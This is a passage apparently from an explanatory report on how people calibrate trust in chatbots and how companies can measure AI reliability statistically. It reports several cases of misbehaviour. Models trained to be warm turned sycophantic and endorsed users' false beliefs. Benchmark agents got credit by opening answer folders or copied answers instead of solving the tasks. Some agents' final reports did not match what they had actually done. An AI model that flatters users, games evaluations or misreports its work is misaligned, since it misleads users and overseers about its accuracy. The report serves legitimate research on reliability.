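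It is unclear how much newer models have changed, because Zhou and colleagues tested models from 2023 and the later studies did not repeat their count of how often models express doubt unprompted. Rabanser and colleagues found that the confidence models report has become better calibrated, but a model that gives a sensible number when asked may still express no doubt in an ordinary answer. The numbers are not always sensible either. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a test, similar to Pictionary, in which Google's Gemini identified fewer than one of the 20 sketches on average but afterwards estimated its score at 14.4.

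Users also might not notice more hedging. They clearly did in both experiments, but those answers opened with the expression of doubt. Real answers can be several paragraphs long, with a brief qualification near the end. Hedging also has to vary with accuracy, or it won't help users decide which answers to check.

### Confidence that people read into a machine

People also attribute confidence to a machine that hasn't written anything. The AI didn't talk in the experiments reported in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), although HotHardware's news report on the research, *The Confidence Trap* (2026), said that people overestimate the accuracy of "smooth-talking AI".

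In the first of seven experiments, 113 people watched another participant and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the chooser seemed, from 0 to 100. Both sets of choices came from the same statistical model of earlier human participants' performance, so only the label and picture differed. The average rating was 54 for the robot and 46 for the person. The gap was similar when the researchers removed the pictures and called the machine a "computer algorithm". It was smaller (63 against 59) when the task was to say which of two countries had more people.

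The ratings were sensible in other respects. People thought the chooser was more confident when it answered quickly and when it correctly answered an easy question. A quick answer from a person often indicates confidence, but a chatbot's speed also depends on the size of the model and how busy the servers are, so it is weaker evidence of confidence.

The extra confidence people attribute to algorithms seems to come from what they already believe about machines. When the task was to name the emotion on a face, confidence ratings for the algorithm and the person did not differ overall. In the last experiment, participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The algorithms then performed equally well, but people still rated the previously better one as more confident, by 59 to 55.

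Colombatto and Fleming found that people who expect a machine to be accurate see its choices as more confident, whereas the press report suggests that people trust AI more because it lacks emotion and visible cues. Expecting accuracy also seems to affect how much people rely on advice. In another experiment, people made a choice, saw an adviser make a different one, and could then change their minds. They did so more often when they believed the adviser was an algorithm, although it was no more accurate than the human adviser.

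A chatbot may therefore seem confident before the user reads anything it writes. How much this adds to the effect of confident prose is unknown, because nobody in these experiments read an explanation or had a conversation. The gap was largest at the start and shrank as people watched more choices.

### Warmth as a sign of good will

Confidence and fluency are cues to an adviser's ability. People also use warmth as a cue to whether the adviser means well. This cue is imperfect even among people, because they tell white lies to spare each other's feelings. But a friend who is kind about a worrying symptom normally also wants the diagnosis to be right.

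Developers can give a model a warm manner without giving it any such concern for accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define a model's warmth as how far its outputs lead users to infer good intentions. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite them more warmly without changing the facts. They then trained five 2024 models on the rewritten responses: Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

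The warm models made more errors than the originals on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes some of the responses. In one, a user asked whether shop-bought vegetarian foods commonly contain hidden meat. A warm Llama model began with "I'm so glad you reached out", then wrote that many of these foods can contain hidden meat.

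The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and 11 when the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London. Agreeing with users' mistaken views is known as sycophancy. The warm models therefore lost the most accuracy when users were unhappy or mistaken, which is when a well-meaning adviser would take most care.

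Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth could explain the errors. The training had not made the models generally less able, since the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The researchers also trained three of the models in the same way on cold, direct responses. Changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and the rates were consistently lower than those of the warm versions. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it to be, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

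A warmer manner went with worse advice in these models. A user can't conclude that a friendly commercial chatbot is less accurate than a curt one, because the two will differ in many other ways. The researchers also used a simple training method, whereas a developer could reward accuracy along with warmth. But companies sometimes get the balance wrong. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic.

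### Human-like manner and trust

Warmth does more harm because people trust warm chatbots more. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether warmth increases trust. Their 115 participants, mostly students, each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0. The topic was biology, US history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships. For 58 participants, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence to minimal, medium or maximal, in all nine combinations. Participants rated each combination on seven-point scales.

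Raising the chatbot's competence from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.3 points, while the same change in warmth increased it by 0.6. Warmth increased ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 1.3 points, and competence had no significant effect on them. Almost all of warmth's effect on trust came from the step between minimal and medium, so a merely polite chatbot may gain about as much trust as one that behaves like a close friend.

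The other 57 participants used chatbots that varied in two kinds of empathy. Expressing understanding of the user's feelings raised trust in the chatbot by about half a point, but appearing to share those feelings made no difference.

The results suggest that people don't simply trust whichever chatbot is nicest. But Kadambi and colleagues set the chatbot's competence with a prompt and collected only ratings, so the study can't show whether the more trusted versions gave more accurate answers. Participants also met all nine combinations in one session, which probably made the differences more obvious than they would be to someone who uses a single chatbot.

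Trust ratings may also predict reliance poorly. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues showed people either a five-minute video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. In their second study, 604 people then answered eight difficult factual questions with two options each, using responses from a fictitious AI system. Those who had seen the companion video believed more strongly that language models have capacities such as intentions and thoughts. But they gave the same answer as the system 77% of the time, compared with 76% for those who had seen no video.

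This shows that people can attribute more of a mind to an AI system without relying on it more. A human-like manner could still increase reliance, since months of friendly conversation are a much stronger influence than a short video.

Participants agreed with 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of the wrong answers may have matched what people already believed. Every response came with an explanation of about 100 words in a similar style, so the prose gave readers little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

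Participants did notice when a response contradicted itself. One such response stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then added that diving in the area was completely banned. Participants agreed with 62% of self-contradictory responses, compared with 85% of consistent ones. Those who had seen the video about machines agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory responses.

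Checking a single answer for contradictions is sensible, but it can't reveal a contradiction between two runs, such as Gemini's opposite answers about the car wash.

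## What people learn from repeated use and visible errors

Most people who depend on a chatbot use it repeatedly. A misleading first impression does little harm if later answers correct it, as happens with confident human advisers once people see them make mistakes. Several experiments published in 2026 show that people learn from an AI system's record. But they often learn slowly, and participants in the experiments that show learning had help that ordinary users rarely get.

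### How far one answer moves a belief

Suppose a user thinks a chatbot has a 70% chance of getting the next question right, and it gets it wrong. How much the user should lower the estimate depends on how firmly they held it. The Beta-Binomial model, a standard way to work this out, represents the belief as a number of imaginary past answers. If the belief is equivalent to ten answers, seven were right and three were wrong. The mistake makes that seven right out of eleven, or 63.6%. A right answer would have made it eight out of eleven, or 72.7%. If the belief were equivalent to 100 answers, the mistake would lower the estimate only to 69.3%.

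In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) used this model to measure how 240 American adults learned about an AI assistant. Each participant completed ten trials of three tasks in random order: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day trip and answering questions about photographs. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on photographs. In each trial, participants answered themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

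Before each task, participants also predicted how their opinion of the AI would change after one right answer and after one wrong one. These predictions show how firmly they held their first opinion. Someone who starts at 70% and predicts 72.7% and 63.6%, for example, holds that opinion as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers. The study therefore measured people against a standard based on their own predictions.

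Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they would under the model (47% to 52%, depending on how the researchers handled unusable predictions). At that rate, the estimate of the user in the example would drop from 70% to about 67% after the mistake. After the AI answered three of ten grammar questions correctly, an ideal learner who also started at 70% would be at 50%. Someone who moved half as far at each step would be at 60%, twice the AI's true accuracy.

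Psychologists call this slowness conservatism and had found it in other kinds of judgement by the 1960s. Some of the slowness may come from how the study measured it. Many participants gave predictions that made no sense, such as expecting to think less of the AI after a right answer, and the strictest analysis could use fewer than half of the 7,200 trials. Errors in the remaining predictions would tend to make people look slower than they were.

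### From one task to the next

Participants also carried their opinion of the AI into the next task. When their rating at the end of one task was ten points higher, their rating at the start of the next was about three points higher, or four in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error because a fully rational user would start afresh on an unrelated task. With real models, some carry-over is reasonable, because a model strong in one subject is often strong in others.

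Much of this link may not come from learning. Some people give higher ratings than others on every task, which would produce the same correlation. When the researchers compared each person's ratings only with that person's other ratings, the three points shrank to 0.4 and were no longer significant. The random order of the tasks provides better evidence. The researchers estimate that people who had just seen the AI get 90% right started the next task only about five points higher than people who had just seen it get 30% right.

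Beliefs about the AI in turn affected how often people let it answer, and so did their confidence in themselves. The paper's abstract reports that self-confidence mattered even among people with the same belief about the AI. The introduction contradicts this, but the results tables support the abstract. With the other factor held constant, a 20-point rise in self-confidence cut the odds of letting the AI answer by about a quarter, while a 20-point rise in belief in the AI increased those odds by almost half.

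People can keep the same opinion of a system's ability across tasks and still decide separately how much control to give it in each one. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used the agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. Their average trust on a five-point scale was 3.1 for emailing a professor and at least 3.8 for each of the other tasks. Most students thought the email was adequate, but all 20 objected that the agent had sent it without showing it to them first. Their objection makes sense because an email can't be unsent, so a mistake in one does more harm than a mistake in a draft timetable.

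### How much errors reduce what people will pay

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured reliance with money in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, because reporting a belief costs nothing. Their 577 American participants first watched an AI tool make ten diagrams from prompts that someone else had supposedly written. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves to reproduce a new diagram, with a reward of $0.50 if it worked. A computer drew a random price, and participants paid that price and used the tool only if they had bid at least as much. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

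The average bid fell by $0.06, from $0.27 to $0.21, as the error rate rose from 10% to 50%. If only the tool's success rate mattered, the value of the chance would have fallen by $0.20, from $0.45 to $0.25. But participants now had to write their own prompts, and a bad prompt could make a good tool fail. For illustration, the third column below assumes that 60% of a participant's prompts would be good enough, which makes the value match the bid in the first row.

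| Errors seen in ten attempts | Value of the chance with perfect prompts | Value if 60% of prompts are good enough | Average bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.21 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.15 | $0.21 |

Even on that assumption, the value falls by $0.12, twice as much as the bids did. Some of this caution is justified, because ten attempts are a small sample and someone with good reason to expect a reliable tool shouldn't take five failures as proof that it fails half the time. Bids also depend on how people feel about risking money. The result fits conservative updating, but it can't show how much of the gap comes from slow learning.

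The tool made its errors on the simplest diagrams for half the participants and on the most complex for the rest. Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy tasks to do more damage, as Dreyfuss and Raux had found with mathematics questions. Average bids were $0.23 after easy-task errors and $0.25 after hard-task errors, a difference that could be due to chance. Easy-task errors did slightly more to lower participants' opinion of how useful AI is to them. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, five easy-task errors led to clearly lower bids than five hard-task errors, but this result came from an exploratory search through many comparisons.

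The researchers distinguish between alignment and clarity to explain why errors on easy tasks mattered so little. A tool's pattern of strengths and weaknesses is aligned if it matches what the user expected, and clear if the user is certain what the tool can and can't do. A calculator does arithmetic better than any person and can't hold a conversation, but nobody finds this confusing. Alignment helps because a user whose expectations are right needs fewer examples to reach clarity. Without alignment, a user can still reach clarity through experience, or because the pattern is obvious.

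The pattern in this experiment was fairly obvious because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of complexity and all the errors were at one end. Anthis and colleagues expect that errors with no visible pattern would reduce reliance more than errors in an unexpected place, but they haven't tested this yet. Language models often make errors with no visible pattern, because a failure may depend on the wording of a prompt or happen in only some runs. A user who sees one failure doesn't know whether to avoid that task or try again.

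### Learning what a confidence figure means

Users may learn to interpret a system's stated confidence more easily than they learn which tasks it can do. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. Participants said whether the AI was right, immediately learned the answer, and repeated this 50 times. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four versions of its confidence.

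| AI's stated confidence | Participants' accuracy, first ten trials | Participants' accuracy, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42% | 69% |

People who saw the overconfident AI started out barely better than chance because they believed too many of its wrong answers. By the end, they did as well as those who saw the standard version. The reversed version was much harder. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of the people who saw it were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

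The researchers describe what participants learned with the equation

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c)),

where c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the probability that the participant gives to its being right. The number b is baseline trust. When the AI states 50% confidence, the last term is zero, so v depends only on b. The number w is sensitivity to confidence. If it is zero, the participant ignores the AI's confidence, and if it is negative, they take high confidence as a bad sign.

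After each trial, the model compares v with what happened and adjusts baseline trust and sensitivity in proportion to the error. If the AI states 90% confidence and is wrong, for example, both fall, and they fall further if the participant had believed the AI. In the model, the speed of adjustment varies from person to person and can also differ between the AI's right and wrong answers. The model correctly predicted 75% of participants' individual judgements.

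At the start, participants typically took a stated confidence of 50% to mean a 65% chance that the AI was right, and 90% to mean about an 89% chance. Those who saw the overconfident AI ended with much lower baseline trust and much higher sensitivity to its stated confidence. They took 50% to mean about a 13% chance, and 90% to mean near certainty. Both changes were correct, since this AI was almost always wrong when it stated 50% and almost always right when it stated 90%.

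With the reversed signal, people who learned to use the confidence figure backwards ended with a sensitivity of about −2.2. The others ended near zero, so on average they had stopped believing the figure. Ignoring confidence would be right for a chatbot that sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong. However, none of the four groups saw uninformative confidence, so the study doesn't show how quickly people learn to ignore it.

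This AI's confidence was also a far clearer signal than the ones language models give. A perfect observer could have used it to judge the AI's answers with 97% accuracy, and a right answer almost always had higher confidence than a wrong one. In the earlier study of exam and trivia questions by Steyvers and other colleagues, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer only 75% to 78% of the time. The results show that people can correct for an AI that consistently overstates its confidence, but learning from a noisier signal would take longer.

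### Abandoning a better forecaster

These experiments suggest that people react too little to an AI's errors, whereas older research seems to show that they react too much. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to act as business school admissions officers and predict how well past students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. In the first of five studies, with 361 people, some participants saw the model's results for 15 students, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

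The model outperformed the human forecasters in all five studies. The forecasters' errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the tasks about students, and nearly twice as large in a task about airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Those who saw both the model's and the humans' results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better.

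In the first study, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.0 out of 5 on average, and those who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.5. Average confidence in their own predictions was 2.7 among people who had seen no results and 2.5 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that could be chance. In each of the other studies that made this comparison, seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in it. Seeing human errors significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one study, although those errors were larger.

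People were right to lose some confidence in the model after seeing its results. In one of the airline studies, people who had seen no predictions expected the model to give the exact rank of 30 of the 50 US states by number of departing passengers, but it got only six right. People who had seen its results expected about 15. But some made the mistake of rejecting the model even though it was the better forecaster. Even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% chose it if they had seen its results, compared with 63% if they hadn't.

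This is consistent with the evidence for conservative updating because the two lines of research use different standards. Biswas and colleagues compared changes in belief with the laws of probability, while Dietvorst and colleagues compared reactions to a machine's errors with reactions to a person's. People can learn too slowly from an AI's mistakes and still forgive the same mistakes more readily in themselves.

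Algorithm aversion is less likely with chatbots for two reasons. First, the admissions model's predictions were off by about 23 percentile points on average, and participants saw every miss, whereas people often don't notice a chatbot's errors. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see. Second, participants had to accept all of the model's predictions or none, whereas chatbot users can nearly always edit what they get. The researchers' follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

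### When nobody reveals the right answer

In the experiments on updating and on confidence, participants learned the right answer after every trial. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without this feedback. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, which were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions on which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

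When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the helpful model persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, and the researchers found no sign that people had learned to tell the two apart. In the weight-guessing experiment by Sah and colleagues, students without feedback also could not tell good human advisers from bad ones.

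People usually relied heavily on the model from the start, and their reliance fell only when feedback gave them evidence of its mistakes. Another of the experiments, also with feedback, compared the language model with human advisers. People followed the model 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%, so they showed no general aversion to the machine.

Commercial chatbots aren't designed to argue for wrong answers, and users can often check an answer against their own knowledge, which was difficult with these questions. But the experiment also made learning easier than usual, because the model was always wrong. People learned to doubt it after four conversations, but they would have much less obvious reason to doubt a chatbot that is right nine times out of ten.

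Trust can also grow with use alone. *Authorship Drift*, a 2026 study of 302 people writing with a language model, found that trust rose by an average of 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale. Writers can judge a draft for themselves, so some of that increase may have been justified.

### Learning in everyday use

In everyday use, people may not know whether they have seen an error. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about plausible but false statements by language models, known as hallucinations. Of those who used language models, 68% had noticed a hallucination, 18% hadn't and 14% weren't sure. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small drop and 31% a large one.

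Some of the large drops in trust happened during the survey, which included an example of a hallucination. One participant wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". This participant had presumably received false answers before but had not learned from them.

In the same survey, 38% said they always check what a model tells them, 51% said they sometimes do and 11% said they never do. These figures may overstate how often people check, because some who claimed to check everything also admitted to accepting the model's summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

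Many participants checked more carefully when a mistake would matter. One described trusting a chatbot 100% when errors were acceptable and 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct. People need more confidence to rely on an answer when the stakes are higher, but the stakes don't change the chance that it is right. Checking only important answers is sensible, but people who do this learn little about the accuracy of the rest.

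Experience is most useful when users can learn the right answer quickly and easily. A programmer who asks for a short script can run it and often find out within seconds if it fails. A firm that asks for the last date to cancel a contract may not discover a mistake until the other party refuses the cancellation. Users also miss some errors entirely. If a chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and the user notices only five of the errors, it will seem 95% accurate. More use won't correct that estimate, because the user will keep missing the same kinds of errors.

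Users also need many answers to detect moderate differences in accuracy. Ten answers can't reliably distinguish a system that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time. A regular user may see hundreds of answers, but they will be spread over many kinds of task, with only a few of each kind.

All this learning depends on the system staying the same, as it did in the experiments. Providers of commercial chatbots can replace the model behind a product without the user noticing. Suppose a careful user has checked 100 answers and found 90 right, and an unannounced update then lowers the accuracy on those tasks to 60%. After 20 more answers, 12 of them right, the user's overall record is 102 out of 120, or 85%. The more experience the user had with the old version, the longer it will take to notice the change. If an update improves the model instead, people may keep avoiding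 tasks that it can now do. Ryser and colleagues list the effect of software updates on trust as a question that still needs long-term research.

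## Estimating reliability from repeated tests

Users see only a few answers of each kind and often don't learn which were wrong, but the company that builds a product can test it on hundreds of tasks with known answers before customers depend on the results. Suppose a team is building an assistant that reads contracts and reports the last date on which a customer can cancel. In a demonstration, it finds the right date in all three contracts. The small firm in the earlier cancellation example needs an assistant that is right at least 99.75% of the time, and three successes are very weak evidence that this one is that reliable.

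### What a clean record proves

If an assistant fails at rate f, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − f)^n. By the usual 95% standard, a failure rate remains plausible if it would produce no failures in n runs at least 5% of the time. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, solving (1 − f)^n = 0.05 gives an upper bound on f of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

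| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% |

The contract team therefore needs about 1,200 runs without a failure to show that its assistant meets the firm's threshold. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the team needs about 1,900 runs in total.

An assistant with 20 clean runs may be far better than 86% accurate, but 20 runs aren't enough to show it. The rule also assumes that the runs are a random sample of what customers will ask, and getting such a sample takes more work than doing the runs.

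### Building the test

The team should draw its test contracts at random from those that customers upload, with their permission. Contracts that engineers invent will probably be tidier than real ones. A random sample may contain few examples of a rare but costly type, such as a contract with several amendments. The team can add more of these, as long as it weights each type by how often it occurs in customer uploads when calculating an overall average.

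Before the first run, the team has to decide what counts as success. A date one day late is a failure, but one that is a week early does the customer little harm. A reply that the contract is ambiguous and needs a lawyer is neither right nor wrong, so the team should count such replies separately.

The answer key also needs checking. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Agents scored higher on these 26 tasks than on the full set. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better, because wrong answer keys had made some agents look overconfident when they were right.

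Agents sometimes get credit for a task by looking up the answer instead of solving it. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online dashboard for the same study, describes two ways to do this on GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling tasks. Agents could open a folder containing the answers, and some went straight to websites that hosted copies of them. The researchers blocked both routes before the final version.

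*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* applied four checks to 84 recorded passes by five agents on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. The checks involved rerunning the benchmark's own grader on the saved output, tracing where the answer came from, comparing the agent's final report with what had happened, and running the task five more times. Only 19 passes (22.6%) met all four checks. On a second benchmark, 42.2% of 180 passes did, and unstable results were the main reason for rejection. The checks are strict and reject a pass if nobody can rerun the grader, so not all the rejected passes are false. But every agent had some passes with no traceable calculation behind them.

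Next, the team runs each task several times, with the settings customers will get. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of such tests, advises against changing the temperature just to make results less variable. Scores may be steadier at a lower temperature, but they would not measure the system that customers will use.

Customers won't all phrase the question as the team does, so the test also needs reworded requests. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. Someone should check that such versions keep the same meaning. In one of their examples, the task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a reworded version names both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify them. Another rewording, from a set not used in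 the main results, changed three checked bags in a flight booking to just three bags.

The team would also add faults on purpose, such as a document search that times out or a scan with a missing page. They would record whether the contract assistant still finds the date and, if it can't, whether it reports the problem or guesses.

A fault test can be milder than its stated fault rate suggests. Rabanser and colleagues set their software to trigger a fault on 20% of an agent's calls to outside tools, and 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy. But according to the published pseudocode, the software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. A fault therefore reaches the agent on about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The researchers acknowledge that their tests cover only a small part of what can go wrong in real use.

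Finally, the team should report results by type of task. Suppose the assistant gets 11 of 300 contracts wrong, an error rate of 3.7%. If 2 of the errors are among 240 simple leases and 9 are among 60 amended contracts, the error rates are 0.8% and 15%. A customer with an amended contract needs the second figure. It is also much less precise, because 9 errors in 60 are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 27%. To promise something about each type, a team needs to test enough contracts of that type.

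### More tasks or more runs

Repeating a task is usually cheaper than adding one, because a lawyer has to work out the right answer for each new contract. A team could reach 300 runs by testing 20 contracts 15 times each. If all 300 runs succeed, the team has good evidence about those 20 contracts. But if the assistant always fails on 14% of customers' contracts, a random sample of 20 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. The upper bound on the failure rate for new contracts is therefore 14%, as it would be after 20 runs rather than 300.

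The same thing happens when some runs fail. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a test result into two parts:

total variance = between-task variance + within-task variance.

The between-task part comes from differences in success probability from one task to another. The within-task part comes from different results on the same task. With N tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

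(between-task variance)/N + (within-task variance)/(N × K).

Extra tasks shrink both terms, but extra runs shrink only the second. The table shows the effect for three agents that each succeed 80% of the time, so each has a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The first is like agent A in the earlier comparison, which always solved the same 80% of tasks, so all its variance is between tasks. The last is like agent B, which solved each task in 80% of attempts, so all its variance is within tasks. Each figure is the standard error, the typical distance between the test score and the true average, in percentage points.

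| How the team uses 300 runs | All variance between tasks | Half and half | All variance within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, once each | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 60 tasks, 5 times each | 5.2 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 20 tasks, 15 times each | 8.9 | 6.5 | 2.3 |

For a fixed number of runs, a team that wants only the average should therefore test as many tasks as it can, once each. But the team can't distinguish these three agents from single runs, and the difference matters to customers. A reasonable compromise is to use as many tasks as the team can prepare, run each about five times, and base any statement about precision on the number of tasks.

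Even the number of tasks can exaggerate the amount of evidence. A system may succeed on all fifty leases written from one landlord's template or fail on all of them, and five wordings of one request don't count as five separate tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* provides formulas for results that come in related groups like these. It also includes a formula for calculating in advance the smallest difference between two models that a test could detect.

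### Retesting after a change

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. The team should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools. It should also test on a regular schedule to catch unannounced updates.

Repeated runs are much more useful in a retest, where the aim is to find out whether the new version is better or worse than the old one. The same contracts will tend to be hard for both versions, so if the team compares them contract by contract, most of the differences between tasks cancel out. This leaves mainly variation between runs, which repetition reduces. Wang found this pattern on most of the benchmarks in the paper. On one of them, HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, models that solve about half the problems need a gap of about 11 points for statistical significance if only their overall scores are compared.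 The gap needed is typically 2 to 4 points if results are averaged over repeated runs and compared problem by problem.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared computer-use agents by labelling each task according to whether the agent succeeded in every run, then applying McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose label changed. Suppose that after an update, the assistant no longer gets 14 contracts right every time, but now does so for 4 others. If the update made no real difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 3% of the time. The team should probably hold back the update, and it can investigate the 14 contracts that got worse.

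Repeated tests need to include new tasks as well as old ones, because engineers who keep fixing failures on the same 300 contracts will end up with an assistant that does better on those contracts than on others.

### The Princeton reliability study

The most thorough attempt to measure reliability across many models is the Princeton study by Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues. They studied how industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge whether a system is dependable, identified four recurring dimensions, and defined twelve metrics to measure them.

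| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives technical faults, changed data formats and reworded requests |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which reflects both |
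| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how much harm results when it does |

The study covered 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted each of GAIA's 165 tasks and the 26 clean airline tasks five times. The overall reliability score averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers kept safety separate because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous in the remaining 1%.

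Researchers found that reliability had risen much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
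| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The first two rows are on different scales, so they don't show that reliability grew a quarter as fast as accuracy. Robustness had little room to rise, since even the weakest agent scored 0.92. Most of the gain in overall reliability came from predictability, and some of that gain may reflect higher accuracy. The predictability score is the Brier score, here 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that reported 95% confidence on every task would score 0.25 if it were right 16.7% of the time and 0.82 if it were right 80% of the time, without getting any better at recognising its own mistakes. Reliability may therefore have improved even less than the overall score did.

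The separate metrics are more informative. Calibration improved more widely than discrimination. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but was still poor even there. If a company had given each model only the airline tasks it was most confident about, most models would have done no better than on tasks chosen at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to distinguish their successes from their failures.

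Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task, so its runs differ more. Consistent failure may also be part of the explanation. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, close to the 0.85 of the most accurate one, presumably because it failed most tasks every time. Agents were also more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. The varying order may not matter to a customer who gets the right refund, but it makes the agent's work harder to audit.

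Recent models broke fewer rules in the airline tasks, but the most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund, an error that would worry a customer-service company.

The researchers list several limits of their study. The two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, and the 26 airline tasks are a very small sample. An agent that succeeded in all 130 runs on them could still fail on about 11% of similar tasks. Each benchmark used only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, and another could produce different results. A language model, GPT-4o, judged the rule violations. The researchers also set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in products that use a higher setting.

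The study's original formula for outcome consistency gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, even four successes out of five. Readers pointed out the mistake, and the corrected scores range from 0.55 to 0.87.

### Whether better models make this unnecessary

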